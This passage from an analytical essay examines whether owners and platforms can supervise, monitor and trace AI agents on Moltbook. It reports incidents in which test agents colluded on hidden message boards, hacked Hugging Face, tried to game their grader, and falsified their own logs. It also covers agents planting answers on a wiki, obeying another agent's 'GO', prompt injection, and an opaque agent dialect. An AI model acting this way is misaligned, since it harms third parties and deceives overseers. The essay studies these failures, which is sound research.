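Agents are also working longer before anyone intervenes. The longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so some of that decline probably reflects justified trust.

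These findings apply only loosely to an agent on Moltbook. An owner has to be present to interrupt an agent while it works. Claude Code users are usually at the keyboard, but a Moltbook agent's heartbeat can fire at three in the morning, when nobody is watching. Programming mistakes are also often reversible, while other people may read a post within seconds.

One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. Everything an agent posts on a forum affects other people, so by his rule an owner would need to review every post.

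Agents can take on some of the work of supervision by asking for help. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not pause at the right moments. Asking also helps only if the owner is willing to answer, and MJ Rathbun's owner was unwilling to do so.

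### What would settle the question

Nobody has measured how long it takes ordinary owners to notice that their agents have done something wrong. Researchers could find out by recruiting owners who agree to an unannounced test. In the following weeks, each owner's agent would do something harmless but clearly outside its instructions, such as joining a discussion that the owner had ruled out. The researchers would record whether the owner opened the record of that action, how soon they noticed the problem, and how soon they stopped the agent.

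Owners who open the record and still miss the problem need better tools. Such tools will not help much if owners never open the record, in which case someone has to give them a reason to look or do the monitoring for them. The researchers could also vary who the problem appears to harm. If owners quickly notice a threat to their own password but overlook an insult to a stranger, that would confirm that incentives are the main obstacle.

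The study should compare several ways of keeping informed, including full transcripts, summaries by the agent, summaries by separate software that reads the logs, and approval of each post. A few dozen owners in each group would be enough to show the difference if the true detection rates were as far apart as Anthropic's 14% and Yan's 60%.

Researchers also need to know how often agents misreport ordinary work. They could find out by comparing a random sample of reports with what the agents did. If one daily summary in a thousand is wrong, an owner with 88 agents receives a wrong one about every 11 days. If one in 20 is wrong, that owner receives four or five every day, with no indication of which ones.

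## Whether harm shows in one agent's record

Even an accurate report covers only one agent. Suppose 500 owners each ask their agent why a free software package is running slowly, and each agent sends the package's maintainer one polite email. The maintainer receives 500 emails, but an owner who checks their own agent's record sees only one reasonable message.

Interaction-level harm arises from what several agents do together and may not be visible in any one agent's record. Groups can also do harm that is easy to see in a single record. For example, if 500 agents try the same stolen password, any one of their transcripts is enough to reveal the attempt.

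Interaction-level harm is hardest to deal with in a multi-principal setting, where the agents work for different people and no one has authority over all of them. Moltbook is such a setting, although Meta can set rules for the site. Research on groups of agents mostly covers the easier case, in which all the agents have the same owner. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for governing agents with different owners, compares ten earlier systems and finds that all ten assume a single owner.

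### How much one owner can inspect

Ruan and Zhang also propose a way to measure how much of a group's activity a person can inspect. They treat the group's software as a network, in which the points are programs and the links are the connections through which one program uses another. A person's inspectability is then:

inspectability = links the person can see ÷ all links

A value of 1 means that the person can see every link, and 0 means that they can see none.

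One obstacle is the number of links to check. If 400 programs have ten links each, there are 4,000 links, and Ruan and Zhang consider it infeasible for a person to check them all once the number is far above 1,000. Ownership is a harder obstacle, because company A cannot see the links inside company B however hard it tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has 30 internal links, B has 50, and another 20 connect the two. A can see 50 of the 100 links, so its inspectability is 0.5.

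If 1,000 agents with different owners all exchange private messages with each other, they form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. Each owner can see only the 999 pairs that include their own agent, or 0.2%. With n agents, the share is 2/n, so it halves each time the group doubles.

| Situation | Links | Links one owner can see | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 agents, all messages private | 91 | 13 | 14.3% |
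| 1,000 agents, all messages private | 499,500 | 999 | 0.2% |
| The same, but the owner has 88 of the agents | 499,500 | 84,084 | 16.8% |
| 1,000 agents, nine in ten links public | 499,500 | About 449,650 | 90% |
| 1,000 agents, all links public | 499,500 | 499,500 | 100% |

Anyone can read the posts and comments on Moltbook, so an owner can follow a conversation between two strangers' agents as easily as one that involves their own. But the owner cannot see those agents' private messages, memory files or instructions. The owner can see that one agent answered another, but not whether a person told it to, or whether the other agent saved the answer and acted on it elsewhere.

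The measure also weights every link equally, so a link that carries a greeting counts as much as one that carries a stolen password. An owner who can see 90% of the links may still miss most of the harm if the most harmful exchanges happen in private.

Ruan and Zhang propose recording every connection on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can quietly alter. Everyone could see the connections, but not what happens inside each program. They expect a group of agents to behave acceptably if each agent answers to its owner and most owners are reasonable, and they designed an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents to test this. The example of the 500 emails is a problem for this view, because every owner in it is reasonable and every agent does what its owner wants.

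### The message board of July 2026

The best-documented case of agents doing harm together began inside OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but they all installed software from the same internal server and discovered they could leave notes for each other there.

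OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can also use.

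According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

The agents were trying to pass their tests. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the hidden strings without breaking into anything, but in their reasoning they assumed that the grader would also check how they had done it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

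OpenAI's two accounts and the outside investigation give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note asking others for a missing file | No one on record |
| Late May | They exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent doing this |
| June 27 | They scanned OpenAI's internal network | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the test and the notes, but advised that the test did not have to stop |
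| July 4 to 6 | Their traffic brought the server down | OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the notes |
| July 8 | They set up a new board | No one on record |
| July 11 to 13 | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out and disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
| July 19 | They gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI connected the two intrusions the next day |

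The new board existed for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack almost ten weeks after the first note. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board* reports that the earlier board held hundreds of thousands of messages by the time OpenAI found it.

OpenAI could read every agent's record and stop all the agents, and no Moltbook owner can do either. It still learned of the danger late because nobody with the authority to act had put the early signs together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the security response on July 5 were unaware of the notes and their significance, although another team had seen such activity in May.

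### What a single record would have revealed

One transcript would often have been enough to show that something was wrong, because the agents' written reasoning was frank. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized." Another called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to take part.

OpenAI already used software to read agents' reasoning in much of its other work, but had not applied it to these tests. It later checked the current version against the records and concluded that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had hindsight and an interest in a good result, but I still find the conclusion believable because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing.

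A single agent's record would have shown only part of the attack, because the work passed from agent to agent. The first agent asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. A second found some, shared them, and the next day discovered a flaw in Hugging Face's systems. A third reproduced the flaw and posted instructions. Hours later, a fourth ran code on Hugging Face's servers and began assigning jobs to the others. Someone who read only the first agent's record would have seen a worrying question about credentials, but not the break-in that followed.

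Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents. Nine had received work that led back, directly or through other agents, to one coordinating agent. Some agents also risked failing their own tests so that the rest could learn from the result. In a table of scores, an agent that failed this way would look like any other that failed. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

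The records were also partly unreliable. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with the falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, unless its monitors use other logs. Either way, an investigator who has only one record has nothing to check it against.

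huggingface.wtf's *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned summary of the evidence, quotes three agents that considered warning people, but says METR found no sign that any agent tried to.

### The cost of comparing records

Comparing the agents' records took far more reading than people could do. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 52 hours of reading. If the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens each, one person would have needed about 34 years of full-time work to read them all.

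The investigators had six days at OpenAI. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

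Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one of the three investigators half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation." Ryan Greenblatt, another of the three, saw no strong reason to think the model would sabotage the work, but he expects sabotage to become a real risk in future investigations.

The message board was much shorter than the transcripts. It contained about 63,000 messages that were not parts of files. At ten seconds each, a person could read them in 175 hours, or about a month of full-time work. So a reader who wants to know whether agents are coordinating should probably start with the place where they meet, then read individual transcripts to learn why they acted as they did.

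### The German wiki

The second case is the one on public wikis, which Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers reported on September 4, 2026. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on collusion.wiki, documents about 18,000 posts by agents using over 3,700 names. Most of the posts were on DSE Wiki, a 25-year-old German site that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade.

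The agents answered timed research questions, usually five in a row. They had plenty of time for the first question and for preparation after it, but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. Many agents received the same questions, so an agent could gain a lot from reading what an earlier one had been asked. OpenAI apparently intended the agents to read the web but not write to it.

The researchers attributed the agents to OpenAI because many of the names referred to the company and 98.5% of roughly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. The tool that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages also usually requested the same page minutes after an edit. OpenAI later confirmed the incident.

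The wiki's administrator was probably the first person to notice, and took the pages for spam. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that, at the peak, the administrator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Some agents worked out the order of the deletions and adapted so that their pages would last longer.

The agents first posted on the wiki on May 24 and began to coordinate in large numbers on June 16. Visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI appeared on June 21, and the posts almost stopped the next day. If those visitors were OpenAI staff, as the researchers believe, the company noticed four weeks after the first post. Digital Trends' *Another can of worms opens about AI agents going rogue* says that unusual network traffic alerted OpenAI. The public found out after 15 weeks, and only because outsiders had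 searched for agents using public websites to communicate.

In this case, one agent's record could easily mislead. An agent that looked up a question and found the answer on a wiki would seem to have done its job. To see the problem, a reader would have to know that another agent had put the answer there and that both were taking the same test. From the public pages, the researchers could see what the agents wrote to each other but not their reasoning or instructions. Fully understanding the case would require both the agents' records and the public pages.

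The researchers think these agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI staff had come across agents using unapproved channels in late May, on June 21 and on June 27, and the company still restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Each team saw only part of what was happening, like an owner with only one transcript.

### Whether people can read what agents write to each other

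An owner gains little from access to messages they cannot understand. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) describes a study by the startup Emergence AI of autonomous agents running on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models. The agents developed shorthand and gave existing words new meanings, and up to half of their messages became unintelligible to people.

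"Up to half" is a maximum, so the usual share was presumably lower. New meanings are a bigger problem than shorthand. A person who sees an unfamiliar abbreviation knows they have missed something, but may not notice when the agents use an ordinary word in a different sense.

For monitoring, it matters at least as much whether another model can read the messages, since an owner could then ask it for a translation. The messages on the July board were strings of abbreviations and agent names, and a METR employee wrote in a post quoted by Mother Jones that the agents had developed "their own dialect." There is still some reason for optimism, because agents that had just found the board began posting almost at once, and GPT-5.6 Sol could follow the messages well enough to help reconstruct the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had written them, so a model from another company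 might have had more trouble.

Moltbook's public posts are usually easier to understand. In September 2026, one agent warned that an agent that fetches a skill (a set of instructions for a task) by name "has given that name a deploy channel", meaning that whoever controls the name can change what the agent does. The jargon is heavy, but a patient owner could work it out. The Indian Express, which quoted the post, describes the site's most popular threads as workmanlike and highly technical.

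### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

Prompt injection is the clearest way for one person's agent to cause harm through another's. Researchers at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway found it in 2.6% of the early Moltbook content they sampled. If such posts were spread evenly, an agent that read the 25 newest posts would have a 48% chance of seeing at least one per visit. The 10a Labs researchers found a lower share of plainly malicious posts, 1.48%, using a different sample and definition. Both figures measure exposure, and many agents will ignore what they read.

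A successful injection leaves a trace in the victim's record, because the planted text has to enter the agent's context to have any effect. An owner who checks the record can find that text, but can't tell from it how many other agents followed the same post. If 300 agents follow a post and recommend a fraudulent product, each owner sees only their own agent's odd recommendation.

An instruction can also be given openly. During the July attack, one agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that the task did not permit real harm to an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it. An owner who skimmed the transcript and saw that the agent had received "authorization" might well assume a person had given it.

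Such influence was common on the board. Of 533 agents active there during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, while a few refused. In one exchange, an agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another rejected the idea. OpenAI had trained the internal model to collaborate with other agents in some settings, which may have made it more willing to accept their requests. The company says it is now teaching its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

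### Evidence that Moltbook agents barely influence each other

Agents on Moltbook seem to adapt to one another much less than people in a community tend to. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined whether the agents become more alike or change through contact, and found that they mostly kept to their own ways of writing, whatever the agents around them wrote.

This is good evidence that ordinary conversation on Moltbook does not steadily draw agents into a common plan. If agents hardly respond to each other, each agent's own record will show most of what it does, and an attentive owner is better able to supervise it than the July attack suggests.

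But an agent that ignores many conversations can still obey a single command. Moltbook's agents, for example, mostly ignored the site's general advice but followed its checklist. A study of average behavior would also miss a planted instruction that affected one agent in 500. And agents could send the 500 polite emails without influencing one another, if their owners happened to want the same thing.

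The agents on the July board had strong reasons to cooperate. Most ran on the same model, many had impossible tasks, and all were trying to get past the same grader. They also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Moltbook agents differ in their models, owners and goals, which should make a large joint effort less likely. But OpenClaw agents don't run inside ChatGPT, so they wouldn't automatically have that protection.

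### How common such harm is

Nobody knows how often agents cause harm that doesn't show in their individual records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Without the number of agents or tasks, this count doesn't give a rate, and it doesn't separate harm by one agent from harm by several. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

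Incident logs would still omit harm that nobody noticed. To find it, researchers could recruit the owners of groups of Moltbook agents that often reply to each other, and ask for the agents' transcripts, private messages and memory files. One team of reviewers would look for harm in each agent's record separately. A second team would look for harm by reading each group's records together. Harm that only the second team found would be interaction-level harm.

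The study would need a fairly large sample. If the second team read the records of 300 randomly chosen groups and found no such harm, the researchers could be about 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than 1% of groups (the usual approximation is 3 divided by the sample size). The researchers should also plant some harmless but coordinated behavior to learn how much the reviewers miss.

When reviewers found harm, the researchers could repeatedly rerun the same agents on the same tasks without contact between them. If the harm disappeared, the contact had probably caused it. If it remained, as it would with the 500 emails, the agents had done the same thing at the same time, and keeping them apart would not prevent the harm.

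Owners who agree to share everything are probably more careful than most, and people who use agents to attack others are very unlikely to volunteer. Even a well-run study would therefore probably underestimate the problem.

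## Whether an agent can be traced to a responsible person

Anyone who discovers that an agent has done harm still has to find a person who can stop it and answer for the damage. On Moltbook, the search starts with the agent's profile, which may show its owner's X account.

### How an owner claims an agent

To join Moltbook, an owner tells their agent to read an instruction file on the site. The agent registers itself and receives an access key and a link for its owner. According to Exame, the owner then has to confirm an email address and post a verification code on X. Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook* reported that Moltbook still required X accounts, not Meta logins, after the sale to Meta.

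A completed claim proves that someone who had the agent's link also controlled an email address and an X account at the time. It doesn't prove who that person was, because X allows pseudonyms and anyone can open an account just to claim an agent. It also doesn't prove that the same person is in charge today, because the owner may have since sold the X account or given the agent to a friend.

Suppose an agent publishes something false about a dentist, and its profile shows its owner's X handle. If the handle is a pseudonym, she needs X to disclose the email address or phone number behind it, which will usually take a court order. The email provider may then have to name its customer, and a throwaway address may lead nowhere. If the owner used their everyday account, which is probably more common, she can identify them quickly.

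The claim also covers only Moltbook. For example, it would not have helped Scott Shambaugh trace MJ Rathbun's owner, who is still anonymous, because the owner had given the agent separate accounts on other sites.

### How many agents have an owner on record

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 17,000 owners and 1.5 million registered agents at the end of January 2026, an average of 88 agents per owner. Mass registration inflated this average. Moltbook did not limit how fast people could register agents, so anyone could register many with a few lines of code that repeated the same request. A handful of people may have created most of the 1.5 million.

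Wiz also does not say how many of the agents anyone had claimed. If the share was 7.3%, as it was in October, the 17,000 owners would have had about 110,000 agents, or six or seven each, which would be much easier to supervise than 88.

On October 1, 2026, Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents and showed 214,000 of them, or 7.3%, as verified and linked to a human, according to Exame. The other 2.7 million or so had no verified owner. Since June the site had added about 24,000 registered agents and 7,000 verified ones. If the newly verified agents were also new to the site, roughly 30% of recent arrivals had a verified owner.

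These figures come from Moltbook itself and count registered agents, not active ones. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* mentions two studies that found significantly fewer active agents than the site claimed. People who register agents in bulk have little reason to claim them all, so the share with an owner is probably higher among agents that post. Exame does not give that share, which would be a better guide to the dentist's chances.

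Meta seems to have valued the link between agents and owners. Vishal Shah, a Meta executive, wrote in an internal post seen by Axios and quoted by TechRound that Moltbook had established "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners." By Moltbook's October figures, about one in 14 registered agents fit that description.

### When someone else may have written the post

Finding the owner helps only if the post really came from the owner's agent. In Moltbook's first days, nobody could be sure of that.

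Moltbook identifies an agent by its access key, so anyone who has the key can post under the agent's name. The site kept these keys in a database, and the code it sent to every visitor's browser included a key to that database. This common design is safe if the database restricts what each visitor can read and change, but Moltbook had not set those restrictions. Wiz's researchers, browsing like ordinary visitors, found the database key within minutes and could read everything. The database held the access keys of all 1.5 million agents, their owners' email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to other services.

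Kirk (2026) points out in *Agents run amok* that someone with a stolen key could take over a popular agent to promote a cryptocurrency scam. Outsiders could also rewrite an agent's existing posts. Even after Moltbook had closed off the access keys, Wiz found that it could still edit any post, and proved it by changing a live one. The exposed records also included the tokens and codes that owners use to claim agents, so an outsider could perhaps have claimed an agent that someone else had registered.

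Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and Moltbook made the last repair just over three hours later, at 1:00 the next morning. But the database may have been open since the site launched on January 28. Another researcher had found the same hole independently, so attackers may have found it too.

If the false post about the dentist dates from January 30, the agent's owner can reasonably say that a stranger might have written it. The public record can't show who did, because a forged post looks the same as a genuine one. Moltbook might be able to find out from a log of the internet address behind each request and a history of edits. The transcript on the owner's computer would also help, although the owner could have altered it.

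The early studies of Moltbook include posts from those days. Forged posts would barely change the studies' averages unless there were a great many, and Wiz does not report any malicious ones. But the agent's name on a single famous post from the first week is weak evidence of who wrote it.

Moltbook replaced every key after the leak, but the new keys have the same basic weakness. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards body NIST, points out that fixed keys of this kind "do not prove identity" and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

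### What the reverse CAPTCHA shows

Moltbook's reverse CAPTCHA, the garbled math puzzle, is a weaker test than the ordinary kind that keeps software out. A spammer may have to pay people to solve an ordinary CAPTCHA, but a person can have a model solve the reverse one for almost nothing.

A correct answer therefore shows only that someone used a model to solve the puzzle. A person could still write the post and use a model only for the puzzle. The test probably keeps out casual human visitors, but it doesn't identify the owner or even show that the same agent is still using the account.

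### Identifiers and signed credentials

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and other researchers propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Similarly, each Boeing 747 has its own registration as well as a model name. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up its safety certificates, its past incidents, or whom to contact to shut it down. The idea best suits companies that run agents for customers, because they can attach the identifiers themselves.

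A plain identifier is easy to copy, so it needs a digital signature. For this, software creates a pair of linked keys. The holder uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and whether the text has changed since. Signatures make it possible to tie an agent to an accountable person without publishing the person's name:

1. The owner proves their identity to an issuer, such as a bank or a government office. The issuer keeps the name on file and signs a statement that it has identified the person who holds a particular public key.
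2. The agent has a key pair of its own. The owner signs a permission for it, which might allow it to post on Moltbook until the end of the month and do nothing else.
3. The agent signs each post, and attaches the owner's permission and the issuer's statement.
4. Moltbook checks all three signatures. It can then tell readers that an identified person is behind the agent, without knowing the name itself.
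5. If the agent harms someone, the victim can ask a court to order the issuer to disclose the name.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, has sent NIST a proposal for tracing an agent's authority back to a human and tying that authority to a stated purpose. An agent that passed work to another agent would have to give that agent narrower permissions than its own. The foundation presents the proposal as a blueprint for combining existing methods.

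Such credentials would have made Moltbook's leak much less serious. The database would have held only public keys, which cannot be used to forge posts, and any post an outsider edited would have failed the signature check. Issuers could also limit mass registration by capping the number of agents per person. If they had allowed five each, 17,000 owners could have had at most 85,000 agents.

But people could still rent out their credentials, and a thief who broke into an owner's computer might steal the private key. A signature also proves only that someone used the agent's key to sign the post. The owner may have dictated the text, the agent may have composed it, or a stranger may have planted an instruction that led the agent to write it. The dentist could find the owner in all three cases, but the owner would not be equally to blame in each.

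Somebody also has to issue the credentials, and as Reid and colleagues found, no widely trusted body does this yet.

### What NIST has produced so far

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Earlier that month, it published a draft plan for a project on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, how an agent could prove its authority to take a specific action, and how to keep tamper-proof logs.

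These are the right questions for Moltbook, but the project will first try to answer them for companies that run agents on their own systems. The initial effort excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, though Booth and colleagues say later rounds might cover agents that individuals run. Companies are a sensible place to start because a company can register its own agents and control what they can access, whereas nobody has that kind of control over the agents on Moltbook.

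In March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST that people and agents already demand more of identity systems than organizations have put in place. According to NIST's August post, a business has little or no control over the identity of an agent run by a consumer, and may be unable to tell the agent from a person, especially if the owner has given it their own password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on replacing passwords, is in the early stages of exploring credentials that tie agents to their users.

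In the meantime, NIST recommends access tokens with a narrow purpose. It also favors methods that require the sender to prove possession of a private key, so that a stolen token is useless by itself. Kirk, who works for Okta, similarly recommends short-lived tokens that an intermediary grants on behalf of a real user. Okta sells identity products, so it has an interest in this advice, but following it would have limited the damage from Moltbook's leak.

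In September, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA finished a guide to protecting tokens (Help Net Security, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, 2026). The guide, which is mainly for federal agencies and cloud companies, covers how long tokens should last, how to cancel them and what to log.

On October 27, NIST published ten principles for agent identity, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes. Under these principles, an agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. The principles cover consumer agents as well as business ones, which improves on the February plan. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully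 meet all of them, and it has not yet published its practical guide to applying them.

That month, NIST and two security agencies also issued ten practices for developers whose agents bypass their controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this guidance leaves victims exposed.

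The practices are voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's agent initiatives in general are not binding regulations, though such frameworks often influence regulators and purchasing rules. Someone running OpenClaw at home can ignore both the practices and the initiatives.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

Moltbook's leak is also a good reason not to give platforms a list of owners' real names. It exposed email addresses that owners had expected to stay private, and it would have done far more damage if the database had also held passport scans.

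People also have good reasons to speak anonymously, such as when they criticize an employer or a government. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995, and American courts generally require some evidence of wrongdoing before they order a website to identify an anonymous user.

In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify their users' identities. Hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two popular services in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because it had not clearly reduced illegal posts.

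It is unclear how far these arguments apply to agents. An owner who dictates a post has the same interest in anonymity as any other writer. An owner who says the agent wrote the post unprompted has a weaker claim to anonymity, because identifying them would not punish them for anything they chose to say. But outsiders usually can't tell whether the owner dictated a post. Many agents also publish personal details about their owners, which would be more dangerous if attached to a real name.

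The arrangements differ in who can find the owner and in what a leak from the platform would reveal.

| Arrangement | Who can find the owner | What a leak from the platform would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| X handle on the profile, as on Moltbook | Anyone, if the handle is not a pseudonym | Email addresses and X handles |
| Real name on the profile | Anyone | Any identity documents the platform kept |
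| Signed credential, with the name held by an issuer | The issuer, and a court that orders it to disclose | No names |
| Personhood credential | Nobody | No names |

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person, and a platform can use it to limit each person to one account. This would stop one person from posing as thousands. It would not help the dentist, because its designers intend that not even the issuer can tell where someone has used it.

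For a forum such as Moltbook, a signed credential from an independent issuer seems the best compromise. Victims would have a way to reach the owner, and the platform would hold no names that it could leak. The issuer could still leak them, though. Where courts are not independent, a government could also use the same route to identify its critics, so personhood credentials are safer there.

### What the law requires of owners

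Moltbook's terms of March 2026 make users solely responsible for their agents, whether or not an agent acted autonomously, according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, which repeats a report by The Verge. Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios* reports that this applies regardless of how much control or supervision the owner exercised. An owner can be as young as 13, or younger with a parent's permission. Moltbook's five earlier rules leaned toward holding the agents themselves responsible, according to Financial Express.

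The terms are a contract between Moltbook and its users. They help Meta shift blame to an owner, but the dentist is not a party to them, so she has to prove her case under ordinary law, such as defamation law. In the United States she probably cannot sue Moltbook instead, because a 1996 law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. So she needs to find the owner, and the terms do not help her if the agent has none on record.

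Owners may need protection as well. In *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, MacCleery (2026) argues that even the most basic legal safeguards cover almost none of what happens to people when their agents talk to other agents. As written, Moltbook's terms would hold an owner responsible even if a stranger had planted an instruction that misled the agent.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers, the systems' users, must assign the oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

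An ordinary Moltbook agent would not be covered even then, because posting on a forum is not a high-risk use. The Act also exempts individuals from a deployer's duties when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that ran the same agent to promote its products would not have that exemption, but the agent would still not be high-risk.

European data protection law may apply to private owners whom the AI Act does not cover. Like the AI Act, it exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that this exemption does not cover publishing other people's data on a website that anyone can read. An owner whose agent posts details about a named stranger may therefore have legal duties toward that stranger.

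Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organizations to decide who is responsible for an agent and when a human must approve its actions. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organizations rather than people with an assistant at home.

Since January 1, 2026, a person sued in California for harm caused by AI they developed, modified or used cannot argue in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. The rule applies to private owners as well as companies. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

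In the best-known ruling on the same point, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer could easily identify the responsible party because the chatbot was on the airline's website.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a private owner is liable for a forum post that an agent wrote unprompted. A private individual who sues for defamation in the United States generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent. If the dentist found the owner, her case might depend on whether it is negligent to let an agent publish posts that nobody has read.

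## What monitoring a platform of agents would need

The dentist can act only after someone notices the false post about her. On a busy forum, automated monitors would have to do much of this detection. These are programs, often themselves language models, that read agents' activity and flag or block some of it. They can run on the owner's machine, at the model provider or on the platform, and their operators can link them so that a warning in one place reaches the others.

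| Place | What a monitor sees | What it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's machine | The agent's instructions, memory, commands and drafts, for every site it uses | Other people's agents, apart from what they publish or send | The owner |
| Model provider | Every call to its own models, from all its customers | Calls to rival models and to models that people run at home | The provider, and its customers through prices |
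| Platform | Every post, comment, vote and private message on its site, with the time | Instructions, memory, and what agents do elsewhere | The company behind the site |
| Links between them | Whatever the others agree to share | Anyone who does not take part | Unsettled |

### On the owner's machine

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "oversight layer" for a monitor combined with a way to step in. The monitor detects that an agent needs attention, and a person or a trusted program then gives the agent more information or rejects its action. Banks do something similar when they freeze an account after a suspicious payment. An oversight layer is useful even if only one owner has it, unlike an agent identifier, which is useful only if other parties recognize it.

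In OpenClaw, the obvious place to attach a monitor is the Gateway, which routes incoming messages and lets other programs subscribe to its events (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*). But an agent usually fetches Moltbook threads with a terminal command, so a monitor at the Gateway might not capture the threads themselves. The monitor would also run on the same machine as the agent, so the agent might be able to switch it off.

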